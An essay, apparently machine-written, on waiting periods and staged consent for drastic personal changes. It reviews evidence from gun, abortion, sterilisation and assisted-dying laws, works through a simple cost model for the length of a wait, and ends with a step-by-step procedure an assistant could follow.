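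American courts disagree about whether states may delay gun sales. Bloomberg Government's *US Law Week April 2026 Circuit Split Review* (2026) reports that one federal appeals court struck down New Mexico's seven-day wait in 2025, while another allowed Maine's 72-hour wait to stay in force during a legal challenge. A law professor quoted there objects that "a right delayed is a right denied". The Supreme Court declined to hear the Maine case in October 2026, according to Newsradio WGAN's *U.S. Supreme Court Declines to Hear Appeal of Maine 72-Hour Waiting Period* (2026).

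The consumer rules differ from the rest because the waiting comes after the purchase. A customer can take a coat home, try it on and send it back, so she decides knowing more than she could have learned by waiting beforehand. This works because owning a coat for a week doesn't change her taste in coats. A right to cancel an identity-altering change is useful only if the later self would want to use it.

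### Whether waiting changes minds

The most direct evidence that a short delay can prevent harm comes from gun sales. In *Handgun Waiting Periods Reduce Gun Deaths*, Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin (2017) studied every change in American states' waiting periods from 1970 to 2014. They compared the change in gun deaths in states that adopted a wait with the change in other states over the same years. Waiting periods were associated with 17% fewer gun homicides and 7% to 11% fewer gun suicides.

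States that adopt a waiting period may differ from other states in ways that also affect violence. The researchers therefore looked separately at 1990 to 1998, because a federal law in 1994 forced 19 states to introduce waits they had not chosen. The estimated fall in gun homicides was again 17%, and the fall in gun suicides was 6%. Homicides by other means did not change significantly, so people prevented from shooting someone do not seem to have killed in another way. The same law also introduced background checks, so the researchers had to separate the two effects statistically.

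Their result for suicide was less stable. It disappeared in models that allowed each state its own long-term trend, and in some models suicides by other methods rose a little. By contrast, *Trends and Disparities in Non-fatal Firearm Injuries among Working-Age Adults* concludes from the wider research that waiting periods may reduce gun suicides but that evidence on homicide is limited. *Effectiveness of suicide means restriction*, an overview of earlier reviews, rated five of the six reviews on firearms as critically low in quality. A delay of a few days probably saves some lives, but it is unclear which deaths it prevents.

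Luca and colleagues suggest that anger passes during the wait, that a would-be killer may miss his opportunity, or that he may not bother to buy a gun. Only the first involves a change of mind. This hardly matters for gun deaths, since the murder is prevented either way, but it matters a great deal when the person wants something that may be good for them, because a wait could stop them from getting it even though they still want it.

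In 2016, Sarah Roberts and colleagues published a study of women who came to clinics in Utah for the counselling that the state required at least 72 hours before an abortion. Of the 309 women they could follow up, 86% had gone on to have the abortion, after an average of eight days, and 8% no longer wanted one. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show how many of that 8% would have changed their minds without the law.

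In 2015 Tennessee began to require an extra trip to the clinic at least 48 hours before an abortion. Jason Lindo and Mayra Pineda-Torres found that the share of abortions taking place in the second trimester rose by more than half. In 2021 Caitlin Myers compared laws that force women to travel twice with laws that let them receive the required information remotely. The two-trip laws reduced abortions by about 9% and increased second-trimester abortions by about 19%, while she found little effect from the one-trip laws. If time to think had been changing women's minds, the one-trip laws should have reduced abortions too. Most of the effect therefore seems to have come from the second trip, which mainly delayed abortions for some women and prevented others who still wanted an abortion from having one.

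### Regret and obstruction

Sterilisation is closer to an identity-altering change, because it is hard to reverse and people live with it for decades. In a large American study published in 1999, Susan Hillis and colleagues interviewed women for up to 14 years after the operation. The estimated chance of expressing regret at some point was 20.3% for women sterilised at 30 or younger and 5.9% for older women. This difference seems to support making young women wait, but among the younger women, those who had never given birth were the least likely to express regret, at 6.3%, although doctors might be most inclined to turn them away.

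These figures record whether a woman ever expressed regret. She might regret the operation after a divorce or the death of a child and still think she had chosen sensibly. The figures also don't show that a 30-day wait prevents regret. A woman of 25 who will regret the operation when she remarries at 35 is unlikely to discover this within a month.

It is easier to see how the rule obstructs women who want the operation. Women often want it straight after giving birth, and a woman on Medicaid who signs the consent form too late has to go home without it. In 2010 Andrea Thurman and Torri Janecek reported on women at a Texas hospital who had asked for sterilisation after giving birth and not received it, for this and other reasons. Nearly 47% were pregnant again within a year, compared with about 22% of women who hadn't asked for it. The rule was meant to protect poor women from unwanted sterilisation,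 but it can also stop them from getting the operation when they want it. It doesn't apply to women with private insurance.

Canada records the outcome of each request for an assisted death, which helps to distinguish people who changed their minds from people who were obstructed. Health Canada's *Sixth Annual Report on Medical Assistance in Dying in Canada* (2025) covers 22,535 requests resolved in 2024, of which people withdrew 692, or 3%. The withdrawal rate was 9.4% for requests assessed under the rules with the 90-day minimum and 2.0% for those assessed under the rules without it. The longer period may have contributed to the higher rate, but people in the first group were not close to death, so they also had more time to find other help.

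In 315 cases, people withdrew because they had accepted another way to relieve their suffering, and in 196 because they had decided against an assisted death after learning more about it. Only 14 people withdrew because they found the transfers or consultations too burdensome. Doctors and nurses supplied these reasons and may have understated complaints about the process. But the reasons suggest that people changed their minds mostly because they received help or information during the wait.

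Another 4,017 people died before they could have the procedure. They should not be counted as people saved from a mistake. Some 1,502 had been found eligible and died before the date they had chosen, which might point to delay, but 1,661 had never chosen a date. Health Canada notes that approval itself can relieve distress by giving patients a sense of control. Similarly, at least 100 of the 637 people who received a prescription in Oregon in 2025 never took the drugs and died of other causes, according to the Oregon Health Authority's *Oregon Death with Dignity Act 2025 Data Summary* (2026). The lawyer might also feel calmer once she knew a treatment was available, and put off using it.

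An assistant's developers could keep records like Canada's. If fewer people go ahead after a wait, the developers should find out whether those who dropped out no longer wanted the change, got it somewhere else, or gave up because of the process. Only the first reason shows that the wait worked as intended.

### How long the wait should be

A longer waiting period prevents more mistakes, but it also keeps everyone with a sound request waiting longer. A simple model with invented numbers shows how to balance these effects.

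Suppose one request in ten is mistaken, and half of the remaining mistaken requests lapse each week. Carrying out a mistaken request causes an irreversible loss of 100 units. Delay costs an average of 1 unit a week for each request, mostly in continued suffering. With no wait, the expected loss is one-tenth of 100, or 10 units. After *t* weeks, the total expected cost is

*C*(*t*) = 10 × 2^(−*t*) + *t*

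The first term is the loss from mistakes that remain after the wait, and the second is the loss from waiting itself. The total is 10 with no wait, 6 after one week, 4.5 after two, 4.25 after three and 4.63 after four. It is lowest when waiting slightly longer would add as much loss as it removes. The first term falls at a rate of 10 × ln 2 × 2^(−*t*), where ln 2 is about 0.693, and the second rises at a rate of 1. Setting these rates equal gives 2^*t* = 6.93, so *t* is about 2.8 weeks.

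More generally, let *p* be the share of requests that are mistaken, *L* the loss from each mistake, *c* the weekly cost of delay and *h* the number of weeks in which half the mistaken requests lapse. The best wait is

*t* = *h* × log₂(*pL* ln 2 / *hc*)

If this is negative, the best wait is none at all. The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Change to the example | Best wait |
|---|---|
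| None | 2.8 weeks |
| A mistake costs 200 units | 3.8 weeks |
| Delay costs 2 units a week | 1.8 weeks |
| Delay costs 5 units a week | About 3 days |
| The person can undo most of a mistake, so it costs only 10 units | None |
| Half of the mistaken requests never lapse | 1.8 weeks |
| The mistaken requests take four weeks to halve | 3.2 weeks |
| The mistaken requests take eight weeks to halve | None |

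Doubling the harm adds only one week to the wait, so even a grave risk doesn't justify waiting for years if bad requests lapse quickly. The wait should be shorter when the person is suffering, because the man who relives an assault every night loses much more by waiting than someone who would like to be more sociable. A reversible change may need no wait at all, provided the person would still notice the mistake and want to undo it. If the lawyer could stop taking a pill but never would, her loss should count as nearly irreversible.

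The last two rows show that mistakes that fade more slowly justify a longer wait, up to a point. If a mistake fades too slowly, waiting achieves too little to be worthwhile. Some mistakes, such as a wrong guess about what the changed life will be like, don't fade at all, so an assistant has to address them in some way other than waiting.

The model also assumes that people with sound requests lose only the weeks they wait. If 5% of those still waiting give up each week, and each loses a benefit worth 20 units, the best wait falls from 2.8 weeks to about 1.9. Nobody has measured any of these quantities for requests to change one's values, so the model cannot justify a wait of exactly 20 days. It does show why one fixed period for every request would be a bad rule.

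### How staged consent works

The lawyer can't learn what the change is like by waiting, so she might try some of it first. Pain specialists, for example, usually test a spinal cord stimulator with temporary wires for several days before implanting a permanent device. If the pain doesn't ease, they take the wires out.

For the lawyer, a staged change would begin with something she can fully reverse, such as a month of leaving work at six. She would learn what a quieter life is like while she is still ambitious, which may be enough if what she really wanted was sleep. The next stage might be a small dose of a hypothetical drug that weakens ambition for a few days. After it wore off, she would compare the two states and decide whether to go on. She would decide again before taking a larger dose, and again before a permanent treatment.

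Asking for consent again can matter even at the last moment. In Canada, people normally have to consent again immediately before an assisted death, and Health Canada reports that 68 people withdrew at that point in 2024. That is only about one for every 240 who went ahead, but those 68 people would have died against their wishes if their earlier approval had been enough.

Staged consent is flawed because each approval after the first step may come from someone whom the previous step has changed, as with Gandhi's pills. This can be serious even when each step is small. Suppose a treatment begins to harm a patient at the first stage, and she has a 50% chance of noticing at each review. The chance that she misses the harm at all four reviews is about 6%. If each further step instead halves her chance of noticing, from 50% at the first review to 25% at the second and so on, the chance that she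 misses it at all four rises to 31%. Even an endless series of reviews would leave a 29% chance that she never noticed. She is more likely to notice the harm at the first review than at all the later ones combined, so the first review should be the most thorough, and it should follow a step small enough to leave her judgement largely intact.

Returning to the starting point before each decision would avoid most of this decline, much as doctors can compare a patient's choices with a brain stimulator on and off. But withdrawal from a drug may make her old state feel worse than it used to, and she would still remember how the trial felt. When a return is impossible or unreliable, an assistant needs a standard that the change hasn't altered.

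| Remedy | What it adds | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A written statement by the earlier self | Records what she hoped to gain and wanted to keep, in her own words | She may have misjudged what would matter, and her later self may dismiss it |
| Fixed stopping points | Prevent one step from leading automatically to the next, and limit the total change | The places to stop are partly arbitrary, and a competent later self can decide to pass them |
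| Outside reviewers | The treatment hasn't changed their judgement, and they may notice what she misses | They may want her to stay as she was, or gain something if she changes |

The statement is the easiest remedy to use, and it makes the other two work better. "I still want to prepare every case properly and to ring my sister on Sundays" gives her and a reviewer something they can check. "I want to be happier" would be little use, because almost any successful treatment would satisfy it.

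At each stopping point, the change should continue only if the person says she wants it to. A stopping point need not be permanent, since her earlier self has no authority to bind her while she remains competent. But an assistant can agree beforehand not to take her past a certain point without a new waiting period, and keep to that when she is impatient.

Reviewers are most useful if their interests differ. Her husband may welcome a change that her business partner would hate, so their agreement counts for more. Two friends who see her every week would probably be better still. Reviewers should report what they have noticed and leave the decision to her. She should choose them before the first step, since afterwards she might prefer people who like the result.

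Together, these remedies give her a chance to discover that she has lost something she meant to keep, while she can still get it back, though they don't make the later decisions neutral.

### A procedure for an assistant

An assistant could apply all this in the following order. A drastic change would need every step, while helping someone become tidier would need only the second step and an occasional review.

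1. **Deal with danger first.** If the person may be suicidal, manic or under threat, help them reach urgent care or safety at once, and postpone the identity-altering change.
2. **Find out what they want and why.** Ask them to explain it in their own words, and whether anyone is pressing them. Look for a smaller change that would solve the same problem.
3. **Decide whether a wait is needed.** Start reversible, gradual changes immediately. Use a wait if the change would be hard to undo or would leave the person unlikely to want to undo it. If it would destroy their ability to question it, decline, because no length of wait would cure that.
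4. **Set the wait and explain it.** Tell the person why they are waiting and when it will end. Shorten it if they are suffering badly, and don't extend it because they still disagree with the assistant.
5. **Use the time.** Give them the evidence, including what nobody knows, and put them in touch with independent advisers and people who have made a similar change. Offer help with the underlying problem in the meantime.
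6. **Write the statement.** Record what they hope to gain, what they want to keep, where the change should pause and whom they trust to review it.
7. **Ask again.** Put the question neutrally on at least two days, in different moods. Let the request lapse if they no longer want it, and check whether the process itself put them off. Consent should also expire, so someone who returns a year later should decide afresh.
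8. **Take the smallest useful step.** Let its effects wear off if possible, compare the result with the statement, consult the reviewers and ask for a new decision. Repeat this for each stage.
9. **Stop when asked.** Stop a continuing change immediately, with medical help if a sudden stop would be dangerous. A request to reverse a completed change may need a settling period of its own.

Some requests are urgent, for example because a patient is losing the capacity to decide or a treatment works only within hours of a trauma. In such cases, a waiting period without exceptions would amount to a refusal. Oregon exempted 193 patients from its waiting period in 2025, 30% of those who received a prescription. An assistant could similarly replace most of the delay with a second opinion and choose the most reversible option available. Someone assaulted that evening needn't wait three weeks for a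 task that might prevent intrusive memories, although they should see a doctor about any drug.

Exceptions can also become loopholes. In April 2026 a witness told a committee of the Parliament of Canada (2026) that doctors had reclassified the witness's father as near death halfway through the 90-day waiting period, and that he received a lethal injection three days later. This is one relative's account, but it shows why someone other than the person applying an exception should be able to check it. An assistant should record why it shortened a wait, and shouldn't shorten one just because the user insists the matter is urgent.

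People can also avoid a wait by using another system, and those acting on impulse are the most likely to do so. Suppose 100 people make requests, 10 of them mistaken, and an assistant imposes a two-week wait. If everyone stayed with that assistant, 7.5 of the mistaken requests would lapse. If eight of the ten mistaken people switched to a system with no wait, only 1.5 would lapse. Using the figures from the earlier example, the wait would then save 150 units of harm but impose 180 units of delay on the 90 people with sound requests.

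The assistant can give the lawyer less reason to leave by helping with her hours on the first night and offering a reversible trial within the week, instead of telling her to come back in a month. If she says she will go elsewhere, the assistant should tell her which risks the wait was meant to address and offer her a copy of her statement. It shouldn't threaten her or pretend that the other system can't do what she wants. If she returns after the change, the assistant should help her stop or review it without first making her defend leaving.
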